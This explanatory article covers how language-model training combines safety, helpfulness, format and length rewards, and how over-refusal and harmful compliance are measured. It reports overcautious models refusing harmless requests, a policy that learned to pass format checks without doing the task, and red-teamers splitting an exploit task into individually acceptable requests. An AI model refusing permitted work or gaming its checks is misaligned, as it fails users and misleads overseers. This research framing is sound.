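# Balancing refusals, helpfulness, format and length in language model training objectives

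## What a combined training objective contains

A language model's training objective is the number that training increases. Developers of chat models build several goals into it. The model should decline harmful requests, answer legitimate ones well, keep to the output format an application needs, and avoid running long. These goals conflict on many ordinary requests, so how a developer combines them affects much of the finished model's behavior.

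Suppose a shop that sells cleaning products has built a help box on top of a language model. The shop's software can read only a JSON object (a standard machine-readable text format) with a single field of at most 40 words. A customer asks which cleaning products give off toxic gas when mixed. This is a dual-use request, meaning it could serve a legitimate or a harmful purpose, and the customer's intent is unclear. The developer's policy is to name the dangerous combinations, with a warning, and to withhold quantities. Under this policy, refusing would be over-refusal, and giving quantities would be harmful compliance. A refusal in ordinary prose would also break the shop's software. A thorough chemistry lesson might please the customer, but it would ignore the format and the word limit, and more detail would bring it closer to giving quantities.

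### From a scored response to an update

Developers deal with such conflicts mostly in post-training, after the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Post-training has two main steps. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example responses. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own responses, a grader (any model or program that computes a score) rates them, and an update makes the better-scoring ones more likely. OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) used both steps, as did the AI company Reflection for Beam, the 501-billion-parameter model described in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). SFT matters to RL because RL can strengthen only what the model already does some of the time. Early in training, Beam rarely abstained when it could not answer a factual question, so Reflection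 built an SFT set with about two abstentions for every correct answer before it rewarded abstention in RL.

In RL, the model being trained is called the policy, and it gives each possible response a probability. A response sampled from the policy is a rollout, and the number it receives is its reward. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a widely used RL method that samples a group of rollouts for each prompt and compares them. The table shows four possible rollouts for the shop's question, with invented scores. The safety, helpfulness, format and length columns each hold one reward term, a component of the total reward.

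| Rollout | Safety | Helpfulness | Format | Length | Total reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal in plain prose | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −0.45 |
| Short JSON warning that names the combinations | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 | +1.34 |
| Long prose lesson with quantities | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1.34 |
| Refusal inside valid JSON | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | +0.45 |

The last column comes from subtracting the group's mean reward and dividing by its standard deviation:

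$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of rollout $i$, $G$ is the number of rollouts in the group, and $A_i$ is the advantage, which sets the size and direction of the update. In the example the mean is 1.5 and the standard deviation is 1.12. The update raises the probability of each token (a word or piece of a word) in rollouts with a positive advantage and lowers it in rollouts with a negative one. Clipping removes the gain from moving a probability too far at once. PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), the older method, needed a second network of similar size to estimate the expected reward. GRPO uses the group mean instead.

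The refusal inside valid JSON in the fourth row is an over-refusal, and training makes it more likely. Its format score lifted its total above the group mean, and GRPO in its basic form gives every token of a rollout the same advantage, so the words of the refusal become more likely along with the brackets. This is partly because the safety grader gives a point to any reply without harmful content. If the grader withheld that point from unneeded refusals, this rollout's total would fall to 1, exactly the new group mean, and training would no longer reinforce it.

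If all four rollouts had been refusals in valid JSON, the update would not have made refusals less likely. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) makes the general point that a group contributes almost nothing when most of its rollouts score the same, no matter how many are wrong.

According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, each batch strengthens a behaviour in proportion to the share of rollouts that show it, multiplied by their average advantage, so a rare behaviour grows slowly even when it scores well. Reflection fitted one constant on a single run, then used an equation of this kind with measurements from before RL to predict how much each reward component would improve across 318 runs. The predictions had a correlation of 0.79 with the actual gains, compared with 0.46 for a simpler forecast based on the best score within several samples.

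### The objective and the KL penalty

Over all prompts, the quantity that training increases has this general form, which Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization*, write in vector notation:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\Big[\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\Big[\sum_{k=1}^{n} w_k\, r_k(x,y)\Big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

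- $J(\theta)$ is the objective, and $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable parameters.
- $x$ is a prompt from the training set $D$, and $y$ is a response to it.
- $\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)$ is the policy: the probabilities it gives to responses to $x$.
- $\mathbb{E}$ means an average, here over prompts and over sampled responses.
- $r_k(x,y)$ is the $k$-th of $n$ reward terms, and $w_k$ is its weight.
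- $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, usually the model as it stood when RL began.
- $\mathrm{KL}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two, and $\beta$ sets how much it costs.

*A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) defines the divergence as the average of $\log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ over responses sampled from the policy. It is zero when the policy matches the reference model, and it grows as the policy favours responses that are unlikely under the reference model.

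Developers include this KL penalty because graders are imperfect and a policy can drift into text that scores well but reads badly. *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner* (2026) reports that optimisation without any constraint often ends in incoherent output, but that the penalty can keep the policy from reaching the best available behaviour. Use of the penalty varies widely. *DeepSeekMath* set $\beta$ to 0.04. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the same company, set it to 0.001 and replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) lists several works that did better without a KL penalty.

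The penalty for diverging from the reference model also favours that model's existing balance between refusing and helping. When the penalty's coefficient $\beta$ is small and the developer updates the reference model during training, the original balance has little influence, and the reward terms mostly determine the new one.

### Who grades what

*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) distinguishes graders that follow fixed rules from graders that are learned models. Grading safety and helpfulness usually requires a learned model, while fixed rules can handle length and most formatting requirements.

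For safety, *DeepSeek-R1* used a reward model trained on 106,000 prompts with responses marked safe or unsafe. The reward model scored the whole response, including the reasoning before the final answer. Beam's safety grader is a language model that passes an answer to a harmless request and fails a refusal, and does the reverse for a harmful request. When a prompt disguises its purpose, the grader's input also includes the intent behind the prompt.

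Both pipelines score helpfulness by comparing responses. DeepSeek trained a reward model on 66,000 pairs of responses, using preferences from an earlier DeepSeek model, and scored only the final answer. Reflection had a judge compare each Beam answer with a fixed reference answer on nine attributes and pick one of five levels, which was converted to a score between 0 and 1. Every two weeks, human annotators rated new responses to 200–300 prompts, and Reflection recalibrated its graders against those ratings.

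The format reward in *DeepSeek-R1* came from a program that checked whether the reasoning sat between designated tags. Reflection used Python checks for constraints such as required vocabulary or output structure, but also had a judge confirm that the response addressed the request. With the Python checks alone, the policy learned to satisfy the constraint without doing the task.

A length penalty can be computed from a token count alone. Reflection reports subtracting a penalty that grew linearly with the length of the final answer, because the helpfulness grader scored longer responses higher. The length term in Beam's objective therefore partly corrects the helpfulness term's bias toward longer responses.

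A rollout need not receive all four scores. DeepSeek assigned each general prompt to either a safety dataset or a helpfulness dataset and used only the matching reward model. This design combines the goals by averaging over prompts, so the share of prompts devoted to each goal acts as its weight. Reflection kept safety tasks at 5% of the RL mixture for the model it trained on safety and conversation, with five harmful tasks for every harmless one.

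### One number and its exchange rates

GRPO needs a single number for each rollout, whose sign determines whether the rollout's probability is raised or lowered. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) write in *Scalar reward is not enough* that an agent with a single-number reward must pursue either one goal or a fixed mixture of several. The usual mixture is a weighted sum with fixed weights. Other rules, such as gates that count one term only if another has passed a threshold, also produce a single number.

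Combining several goals into one score determines how much of one goal makes up for a loss in another, whether or not anyone chose those trade-offs. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026), which trains models that use software tools, adds a safety score between 0 and 3 to a format score between 0 and 2, then subtracts a length penalty. The penalty for a turn of $L$ tokens is $\max(0, (L-400)/400)$, so one point of safety offsets 400 tokens beyond the first 400. A turn of 1,600 tokens loses three points, as much as the safety score can add.

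Beam's training on factual questions weighs abstentions against answers in a way that is easier to defend. A correct answer gets a reward of 1, an abstention 0.5 and a wrong answer 0. If the model has probability $p$ of being right, its expected reward for answering is $p$, so answering is better than abstaining only when $p$ is above 0.5. If Reflection had set the reward for abstaining at 0.8, that threshold would have been 0.8. DeepSeek added a reward for keeping the reasoning in one language because readers preferred the result, even though its own tests showed a slight loss of performance.

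Vamplew and colleagues point out that no single number can represent a strict ranking, in which the second goal counts only when the first is tied. Reflection's written principles rank safety this way, as an invariant that lower principles may never override. The training results looked more like a trade-off between safety and helpfulness. During RL, refusal of harmful requests rose by 8.3% relative to the SFT model, while compliance with harmless requests fell by 10.5%. When Reflection then merged this model with one it had trained for coding and reasoning, refusal of harmful requests fell by 4.4% and compliance with harmless requests rose by 9.9%.

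Combining the terms can also distort their relative weights. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) shows that dividing by the standard deviation, as GRPO does, can erase differences between combinations of scores.

### Helpfulness against harmlessness

Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) documented the central conflict, between helpfulness and harmlessness, in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They collected two separate sets of human judgments. For one, crowdworkers asked for help and chose the more helpful of two responses. For the other, crowdworkers tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the more harmful response. Reward models trained on only one set did much worse than chance on the other. The conflict was smaller in larger models. Raising the weight on harmlessness from 1 to 10 reduced accuracy on helpfulness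 by 7.4% in their smallest model, with 13 million parameters, and by 1.5% in one with 52 billion.

The policies showed the conflict too. Many early ones recommended therapy or professional help to any user who expressed even slight displeasure. Bai and colleagues concluded that they had over-optimised harmlessness and under-optimised helpfulness. Their explanation still holds up. A stock refusal earns a very good harmlessness score and is easy to learn, while being helpful takes many different skills. The data made the problem worse. Crowdworkers had marked the worse response to a provocation and never the best one, so the data contained little about what a good reply would look like. A larger share of helpfulness prompts partly fixed the problem. *Constitutional AI* (2022), Anthropic's follow-up, started from a model trained only on the helpfulness data and then trained it for harmlessness.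 Later pipelines such as DeepSeek's and Reflection's used a separate grader for each goal.

The standard way to picture the conflict is to plot each model on two axes. Li and colleagues trained Mistral-7B, a small open model, in several ways and reported average scores on both goals, where higher is better:

| Training | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 2.33 | 1.78 |
| RL for helpfulness only | 9.52 | −11.77 |
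| RL for harmlessness only | −7.21 | 13.05 |
| Safe RLHF, an earlier method for both goals | 5.02 | 1.83 |
| GAPO, their own method for both goals | 7.48 | 7.92 |

GAPO beats both SFT and Safe RLHF on both axes, so there is no reason to pick either of those if only these two scores matter. Among the other three models, a better score on one axis always comes with a worse score on the other. Those three form the table's Pareto frontier, the set of outcomes in which no goal can improve without making another worse. A frontier drawn from tested models is provisional, since the next model may lie beyond it. The same caution applies to Beam, which Reflection places on the frontier of the models it compared. Beam refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests and complies with 81.5% of harmless ones.

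Maximizing a weighted sum can miss some points on a frontier. Suppose one model refuses 95% of harmful requests and answers 60% of harmless ones, a second does the reverse, and a third manages 75% on both. None of them beats another on both measures, so all three are on the frontier. With equal weights, the lopsided models average 77.5% and the balanced one 75%. With any other weights, one of the lopsided models scores higher still, so no choice of weights selects the balanced model. Vamplew and colleagues give the general result for frontiers that bend inwards, and *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) applies it to language models. In theory, flipping a coin between the two lopsided models for each conversation would average 77.5% on both measures, but a customer with an ordinary question would then get the cautious model half the time.

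## How over-refusal and harmful compliance are measured

To place a model on a frontier like these, testers send it requests whose correct treatment they have settled in advance, then count its mistakes. Every response falls into one cell of a two-by-two table:

| | The model answers | The model declines |
|---|---|---|
| It should answer | Correct answer | Over-refusal |
| It should decline | Harmful compliance | Correct refusal |

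The over-refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that a model declines, and the harmful-compliance rate is the share of harmful requests that it answers. A plain refusal rate, the share of all requests that the model declines, counts both kinds of request together, so it can hide large differences between models. Suppose two models each receive 900 harmless requests and 100 harmful ones. The first declines 10 harmless requests and 90 harmful ones, and the second declines 60 harmless requests and 40 harmful ones. Both have a refusal rate of 10%, but the second model complies with 60% of the harmful requests, compared with 10% for the first, and declines six times as many harmless ones.

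The share of refusals that are mistakes also depends on how many requests are harmful. Suppose one request in a thousand is harmful, and a model declines 95% of harmful requests and 1% of harmless ones. Out of a million requests, it correctly declines 950 and wrongly declines 9,990, so about 91% of its refusals are mistakes. On a product with heavy traffic, even an over-refusal rate well below 1% affects many people.

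### Building the test sets

An over-refusal test needs harmless requests that a cautious model might decline. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 handwritten ones, many of which use an alarming word in an innocent sense, such as a question about how to kill a Python process. It also includes 200 contrasting prompts that a model should decline, because a model that answers everything would get a perfect score on the harmless ones. With its default instructions, Meta's open model Llama 2 fully refused 38% of the harmless prompts and partly refused about another 20%.

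Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) used language models to write the prompts in *OR-Bench*. The models produced harmful requests and rewrote them into harmless ones that still looked suspicious, and other models then filtered out any that remained harmful. The benchmark contains 80,000 harmless prompts, including a harder subset of about 1,000, and 600 harmful prompts for contrast. Among the models tested, those that declined more of the harmful prompts also tended to decline more of the harmless ones. Automation makes a large test easier to build, but if the filtering models misjudge a prompt, it is mislabeled in the test.

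*FORTRESS* (2025), from the data company Scale AI, pairs each of its 500 harmful prompts with a harmless one on a similar subject, so a model cannot do well by refusing everything about a subject such as explosives. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a lower risk score than Gemini 2.5 Pro (about 14 out of 100, compared with 66) but a higher over-refusal score (about 22, compared with 1.4), so either score alone would give a misleading picture of the two models.

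Invented prompts may not resemble what people actually ask, so OpenAI also draws on real conversations. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from anonymised ChatGPT traffic and graded four responses to each. More than half of the prompts were about illicit wrongdoing. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, relies on a set called Production Benchmarks, which OpenAI built around cases that its existing models were not yet handling well. The conversations OpenAI collects for it run over several turns and cover several languages, and language models grade the responses.

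Measured failure rates can depend more on which conversations testers sample than on which model they test. On the challenging set, 17.8% of GPT-5.5's responses in the harassment category failed. Using a sample meant to represent ordinary traffic, OpenAI estimated that 0.0466% of outputs from the preceding model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, would violate its harassment policy. OpenAI judged the two models to be about equal on the challenging set, so nearly all of the difference comes from the choice of conversations.

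### Who decides the right answer

The correct label depends on the developer's policy. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) divides that policy into a content policy, which defines which requests are unsafe, and a behaviour policy, which assigns each kind of request a response: a brief refusal, a more sympathetic refusal, or compliance. Under the paper's policy, a model should comply when a user asks it to classify a hateful text, since it does not have to write anything hateful. Where the instructions are vague, annotators fall back on their own preferences. When rating responses to messages about self-harm in one experiment, some annotators favoured those that gave a US suicide hotline number, which is useless to people elsewhere.

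Dual-use requests are the hardest to label. Yuan and colleagues labelled each prompt benign, dual-use or malicious from its text alone, and they acknowledge that such judgements are subjective. Their example is a request to exploit a buffer overflow, a common software flaw, which could come from a security tester or a criminal. Their automatic classifier tended to label such prompts malicious. A two-by-two table based on those labels would count some over-refusals as correct refusals.

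Yuan and colleagues also give two prompts that ask for the same electrical specifications for igniting a pyrotechnic charge remotely. One reads like an engineering exercise and the other is blunter. OpenAI's o3 model answered the first in full and refused the second. One of those responses must be an error if the policy concerns only what the answer contains, but both could be correct if it concerns the user's apparent intent.

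Labels change when the policy changes. Under OpenAI's older rule on illicit behaviour, the label depended on whether the prompt requested instructions for wrongdoing. It now depends on whether the response would make harm materially easier, so a broad overview of, for example, the methods car thieves commonly use is allowed. A refusal that was correct under the old rule can be an over-refusal under the new one, even if the model has not changed.

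Developers also find errors in their own labels. GPT-5.5 scored 0.868 in the hate category of the challenging set, and OpenAI traced the result to requests to translate offensive text, which its policy allows.

Labelling one request at a time can miss harm that builds up over several. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes a test in which the security firm Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours trying to get the model to reproduce software exploits. The testers reported 11 possible breaches. Anthropic judged one to be permitted work on finding and patching a flaw. In the other ten, the testers had split the task into requests that were each acceptable under the policy, and in four of those sessions they obtained a working exploit with help from a weaker model. Labelling each request separately would have counted all of these responses as correct.

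### Separate rates, F1 and curves

Reporting the two error rates separately keeps the most information, but it does not always produce a ranking. Some researchers therefore combine the rates into an F1 score, the harmonic mean of two success rates:

$$F_1 = \frac{2su}{s+u}$$

Here $s$ is the share of harmful requests that the model handles safely, and $u$ is the share of harmless requests that it answers. A model that refuses everything has $s=1$ and $u=0$, so its F1 is 0, whereas an ordinary average would give it 50%. But the formula treats $s$ and $u$ alike, so two models can share a score while making different mistakes. Suppose each of these receives 10,000 requests, 100 of them harmful:

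| Model | $s$ | $u$ | F1 | Harmful compliance | Over-refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 99% | 90% | 94.3% | 1 | 990 |
| Permissive | 90% | 99% | 94.3% | 10 | 99 |

The permissive model gives nine more harmful answers and makes 891 fewer over-refusals. The cautious model is preferable only if an average harmful answer does more damage than 99 over-refusals. That seems doubtful for questions about lock-picking and obvious for questions about nerve agents, so either model could be preferable at the same F1, depending on the subject.

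Results from Mu and colleagues show how much depends on this weighting. Their baseline trained only for helpfulness reached an F1 of 95.8, while their baseline trained with human feedback on safety reached 91.7. Their rule-based method reached 97.1, with safety comparable to the human-feedback baseline and far fewer over-refusals, which suggests that over-refusal lowered that baseline's score. A developer who cared mainly about preventing harm could reasonably rank the human-feedback baseline above the helpfulness-only one.

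A curve shows the trade-off between over-refusal and harmful compliance more fully than a single score. To draw one, the developer trains several versions of a model with different weights on safety, or different shares of safety prompts, and plots both error rates for each version. A new training method improves the trade-off if its curve lies closer to zero on both axes. If the method only moves the model to another point on the old curve, it has just made the model more cautious or more permissive.

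With only one pair of over-refusal and harmful-compliance rates per model, it can be impossible to tell whether a model has a better trade-off or is just more cautious. For example, Anthropic found that on coding requests related to cybersecurity, Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also over-refused more, which is consistent with either explanation. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra handles harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.6 and GPT-5.5 and is also more helpful on legitimate ones, which suggests a better trade-off.

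### Partial answers and severity

A yes-or-no label works for a flat refusal or complete harmful instructions, but many responses fall in between. In one of Anthropic's tests, Fable 5.1 declined to name the injection dose a user had asked for, then gave specific details on making an injection safer. Anthropic grades conservatively and counted many such responses as failures because of their procedural detail, even though many actively discouraged drug use. A binary score weights each of these failures the same as full instructions for a weapon.

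Binary over-refusal scores can also miss unhelpful answers. Anthropic counts the harmless requests that a model declines to engage with, so a response with many warnings and little useful content could still pass. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI also looked at whether the model added excessive or judgemental caveats.

Several tests use finer scales. Röttger and colleagues had a separate label for partial refusals in *XSTest*. In *FORTRESS*, graders answer between four and seven yes-or-no questions about each response to a harmful prompt, so the score reflects how much of the dangerous content it contained. Yuan and colleagues rate helpfulness from 1 to 4:

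| Score | Response |
|---|---|
| 1 | A flat refusal, or an irrelevant reply |
| 2 | Safety information or general guidance, but no direct help with the task |
| 3 | A partial answer, or concrete alternatives that advance the user's goal |
| 4 | A full, detailed answer |

Yuan and colleagues average the helpfulness score only over responses that a grader has marked safe, so a detailed harmful answer earns no credit. But if a model answers difficult dual-use questions unsafely, its average then covers mostly easier questions, and it can look more helpful than a safer model whose average includes the difficult ones. The helpfulness average should therefore be reported with the safety rate. The safety label is binary, and Yuan and colleagues assessed the severity of failures separately, finding that their training method reduced it.

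### Figures from the 2026 system cards

Anthropic tests its models on single requests using two sets of prompts, one clearly harmful and the other sensitive but harmless. Both sets cover 16 policy areas and seven languages. It runs each model twice, once through its programming interface (API) with no added instructions and once on its consumer site, claude.ai, with a system prompt (standing instructions that precede the conversation). The table converts Anthropic's harmless-response rates into harmful-compliance rates, so lower is better throughout.

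| Model | Harmful compliance, API | Harmful compliance, claude.ai | Over-refusal, API | Over-refusal, claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 5.33% | 0.47% | 0% | 0.34% |
| Opus 5 | 3.66% | 1.46% | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Sonnet 5 | 3.33% | 0.80% | 0.59% | 1.54% |
| Fable 5 | 3.06% | 0.46% | 0.01% | 0.59% |

On the API, Fable 5.1 has the lowest over-refusal of the four models and the highest harmful compliance. Anthropic attributes most of the gap between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 to questions about illegal drugs, where the injection response above was typical. The system prompt reduces harmful compliance and raises over-refusal in every model, so a developer can shift the balance after training. For Fable 5.1, it reduced harmful compliance by almost five percentage points and raised over-refusal by a third of a point. On claude.ai, Fable 5.1 complies with harmful requests at the same rate as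 Fable 5, within the margin of error, and refuses fewer harmless ones.

OpenAI's category scores come from the much harder production set. Besides the harassment and hate results, GPT-5.5 scored 0.846 on violence and 0.959 on self-harm. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra did at least as well as GPT-5.6 Sol on every safety evaluation in the version of the set used for Astra. Google's model card for Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) instead lists percentage changes from Gemini 2.5 Pro, including a change in unjustified refusals. These changes alone do not show how often either model refused.

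These numbers don't show that Fable 5.1, at 94.67% on harmful requests through the API, is safer than GPT-5.5, at 82.2% on harassment. OpenAI chose long conversations that its earlier models had handled badly, while Anthropic's figure comes from single prompts. Each company grades against its own policy with its own graders. OpenAI runs safety tests at the lowest available reasoning setting because most usage happens there, while Anthropic ran Fable 5.1 with reasoning on, the only mode available. Both companies' tests leave out the additional safeguards used around the model in the finished product.

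Comparisons over time are only slightly safer. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI checked whether the model's output was disallowed. For GPT-6 Astra, it also checked the model's actions, and it warns against comparing scores directly with those from older cards. In *GPT-5.6*, part of a series of system card reviews, Mowshowitz complains that changes of method make many measurements incompatible with earlier ones, and proposes that Anthropic and OpenAI run their tests on each other's models. That would settle more than another internal benchmark could, although the labels would still reflect the policy of whichever company supplied the test.

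Public tests allow comparison across companies, but the older ones no longer separate leading models well. Current models refuse few of XSTest's 250 harmless prompts, and each refusal changes the rate by 0.4 percentage points. Even a model that refused none could have a true over-refusal rate as high as about 1.2% on similar prompts, at 95% confidence. OpenAI introduced the production set because it considers its Standard evaluations relatively saturated. Anthropic's test of harmless requests is also nearly saturated, since every model in the table refuses less than 0.6% of them on the API. In February 2026, Anthropic included experimental, more difficult requests in a system card.

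### Refusals in deployed products

Fable 5.1's over-refusal rate of 0% describes the model alone. In the product, Anthropic adds classifiers, separate programs that check for risky content in areas such as biology and cybersecurity and can block a request that the model would have answered. Anthropic says the cybersecurity classifiers will still block some harmless uses, though fewer by mistake than Fable 5's did at launch.

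Outside testers of Fable 5 often encountered these blocks. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the testing firm Vals AI reported refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions, and evaluators running Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, reported refusals on about 35% of tasks. In some cases the system switched to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, partway through. Vals AI published one set of scores that included the older model's answers and another that counted every refusal as a failure. A user loses less by receiving a weaker answer than by receiving none, but a binary refusal rate doesn't capture that difference.

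Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reported in August that Anthropic had cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false positives, while still barring work in virology and toxicology. The figure counts blocks, so it does not give the share of harmless biology questions that are still blocked, but it does show how quickly a product's refusal rate can change. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, an unsigned test that put harmless exam questions to Fable 5, warns that its results describe the classifier only at the time of testing, because Anthropic can retune it without changing the model.

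User complaints are weaker evidence, but they can reveal failures that a fixed test set misses. The AI Downside's *Gemini's Stricter Filters Are Refusing Harmless Prompts* (2026), an article based largely on forum posts, collects complaints about Google's Gemini app after an update in late August. Users reported that the app blocked fiction that mentioned blood, and one said it flagged a question about converting a document to Markdown, a simple text format, as a security risk. The app's rating on Google's Play Store reportedly fell from 4.66 to 3.86 stars in the reviews that followed. Neither the posts nor the rating gives an over-refusal rate, because people seldom post about requests that worked and the rating also reflects everything else about the app. The Markdown question would still make a good test prompt, because it contains none of the alarming words that XSTest was designed around.

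## How graders score refusals and safe answers

How often a model over-refuses depends largely on how graders scored its refusals during training. Stock refusals are easy to learn, so scoring them even slightly too high can make refusing the model's default.

### How a preference grader comes to favour refusals

A preference grader is a reward model that learns from pairs of responses to the same prompt, where an annotator has marked the better one. Training usually minimises this loss, averaged over the pairs:

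$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^{+}) - r(x,y^{-})\big)$$

Here $r$ is the grader's score, $y^{+}$ and $y^{-}$ are the better and worse responses to prompt $x$, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The loss shrinks as the better response's score rises relative to the worse one's. The formula doesn't include the developer's policy on refusals, so the grader can learn that policy only from which responses were labeled better.

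Suppose refusals won three out of every four comparisons with other responses, and the grader could detect only whether a response was a refusal. Its best fit would be a fixed bonus $c$ for every refusal, with $\sigma(c) = 3/4$, which gives $c = \ln 3 \approx 1.1$. A refusal to share a bread recipe would get the same bonus as a refusal to explain how to build a bomb. A real grader also takes the prompt as input, so it can learn that refusals of harmless requests should lose, but only from comparisons in which they do lose.

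Mu and colleagues at OpenAI trained a baseline model on human safety data, and after the first RL run it refused every harmless prompt in the test set and had a perfect safety score. Annotators had collected four varied responses to each prompt and rated them from 1 to 7. Their instructions did not specify how many harmless prompts should have a refusal among their bad responses, and only a third did. As a result, refusals served as good examples three times as often as bad ones, and the reward model scored needless refusals almost as high as helpful answers. The safety comparisons made up only 1% of the reward model's data. To correct them, the researchers replaced one of the poorer responses to each harmless prompt with a refusal from a list of about 50. A second model trained on the corrected data did not refuse everything.

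A separate safety grader has the same problem when it is the only source of reward. In the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), Alibaba's Qwen team trained a 4-billion-parameter model on harmful prompts, with a reward of 1 if a safety classifier rated both the reasoning and the answer safe, and 0 otherwise. With reasoning mode off, the model's refusal rate on a test set of 2,000 harmful and 210 harmless prompts rose from 12.9% to 96.6%, so it must have refused at least 64% of the harmless prompts.

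The team then added a helpfulness grader and capped the reward at −5 for a refusal and −10 for an unsafe response. The refusal rate fell to 5.3%, while WildGuard, an outside classifier, rated 98.1% of the responses safe. Since most of the test prompts were harmful, the model must have responded to many of them safely without flatly refusing.

### Rule-based rewards

Mu and colleagues' 2024 method uses written rules, rather than preference data, to determine when a model should refuse. It starts from their content and behaviour policies, which in these experiments covered erotic content, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm. Together, the policies assign each request a brief "hard" refusal, a sympathetic "soft" refusal (for users considering self-harm) or compliance.

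The researchers broke the three response types down into 21 yes-or-no propositions about a response, such as that it contains an apology, uses judgmental language about the user, or includes disallowed content. Language models answer narrow questions like these more accurately than they rate a response against a whole policy. A grader model processes the prompt and the response, and the probability it assigns to "yes" for each relevant proposition becomes a feature. The grader was a model trained only for helpfulness, which identified disallowed content more precisely. Five more features are the probabilities that the response belongs to each of five classes, from ideal to disallowed.

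The total reward adds a weighted sum of these features to the score from a reward model trained only on helpfulness:

$$R_{\text{total}}(x,y) = R_{\text{help}}(x,y) + \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\,\phi_i(x,y)$$

Each $\phi_i$ is a feature and $w_i$ its weight, and $N$ is between 18 and 23, depending on the response type. The researchers did not choose the weights by hand. They had a model write four responses to each prompt, such as a perfect refusal, two flawed refusals and one response with the disallowed content, and the rules determined the correct ranking. For every pair in which $y_a$ should rank above $y_b$, the fitting procedure then minimised a hinge loss:

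$$\max\big(0,\; 1 + R_{\text{total}}(x,y_b) - R_{\text{total}}(x,y_a)\big)$$

The loss is zero once the better response's total reward is at least 1 higher than the worse one's. Suppose the helpfulness model gives bomb instructions a score of 2.0 and a polite refusal 0.5. A weight of −2.5 on the feature for disallowed content lowers the instructions to −0.5, exactly 1 below the refusal. Because the loss uses the total reward, the fitted weights compensate for the helpfulness model's errors. This mattered because the helpfulness model alone did not separate perfect refusals from disallowed content.

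Fitting takes a few minutes on a laptop, and about 300 prompts per response type were enough for a low error rate. Humans labeled only 518 responses, which the researchers used to tune the grader's instructions.

### Results and ablations

Researchers on the team compared the trained models by labelling their responses to 283 harmless and 70 harmful prompts, without knowing which model wrote each response.

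| Training | Not unsafe | Not over-refusing |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| With human safety data (corrected) | 100% | 84.7% |
| With rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% |

The rules removed most of the over-refusal that came with the human data, but made the model somewhat less safe. The "not unsafe" column makes the helpfulness-only model look safer than it is, because the column also counts responses to harmless prompts. On 790 unsafe prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, that model avoided disallowed content in only 69.3% of responses, compared with 96.0% for the rule-based model and 99.8% for the model with human safety data.

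Mu and colleagues also tested graders of four sizes. The smallest answered 43.8% of the yes-or-no questions correctly and the largest 93.6%. With larger graders, the trained model's safety stayed about the same and its over-refusal fell. Ranking errors may explain this pattern. With the smallest grader, the reward ranked a worse response above the ideal one in 32.7% of comparisons on harmless prompts, but in only 5.2% on prompts that called for a hard refusal. With the largest, these rates were 1.5% and 0.3%. A developer who uses a small grader may therefore get a model that refuses far too much, even if a safety test shows no change.

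Raising the ratio of prompts the model should refuse to prompts it should answer made the model safer but increased over-refusal. Adding more safety prompts of all kinds also made it safer and increased over-refusal only slightly. Hand-set weights generally led to more over-refusal than fitted ones. Adding the rules to the overcautious reward model trained on human safety data cut over-refusal by 16 percentage points, so the rules can correct a flawed reward model without replacing it.

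Later work uses a similar style of scoring. *Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026) uses Qwen3Guard as the grader and gives a safe response to a harmful prompt 1.5 points. On a sensitive prompt that the model should answer, a safe response earns 0.5 points and compliance earns another 1.0, so a refusal loses two-thirds of the available points.

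### Graders for models that reason

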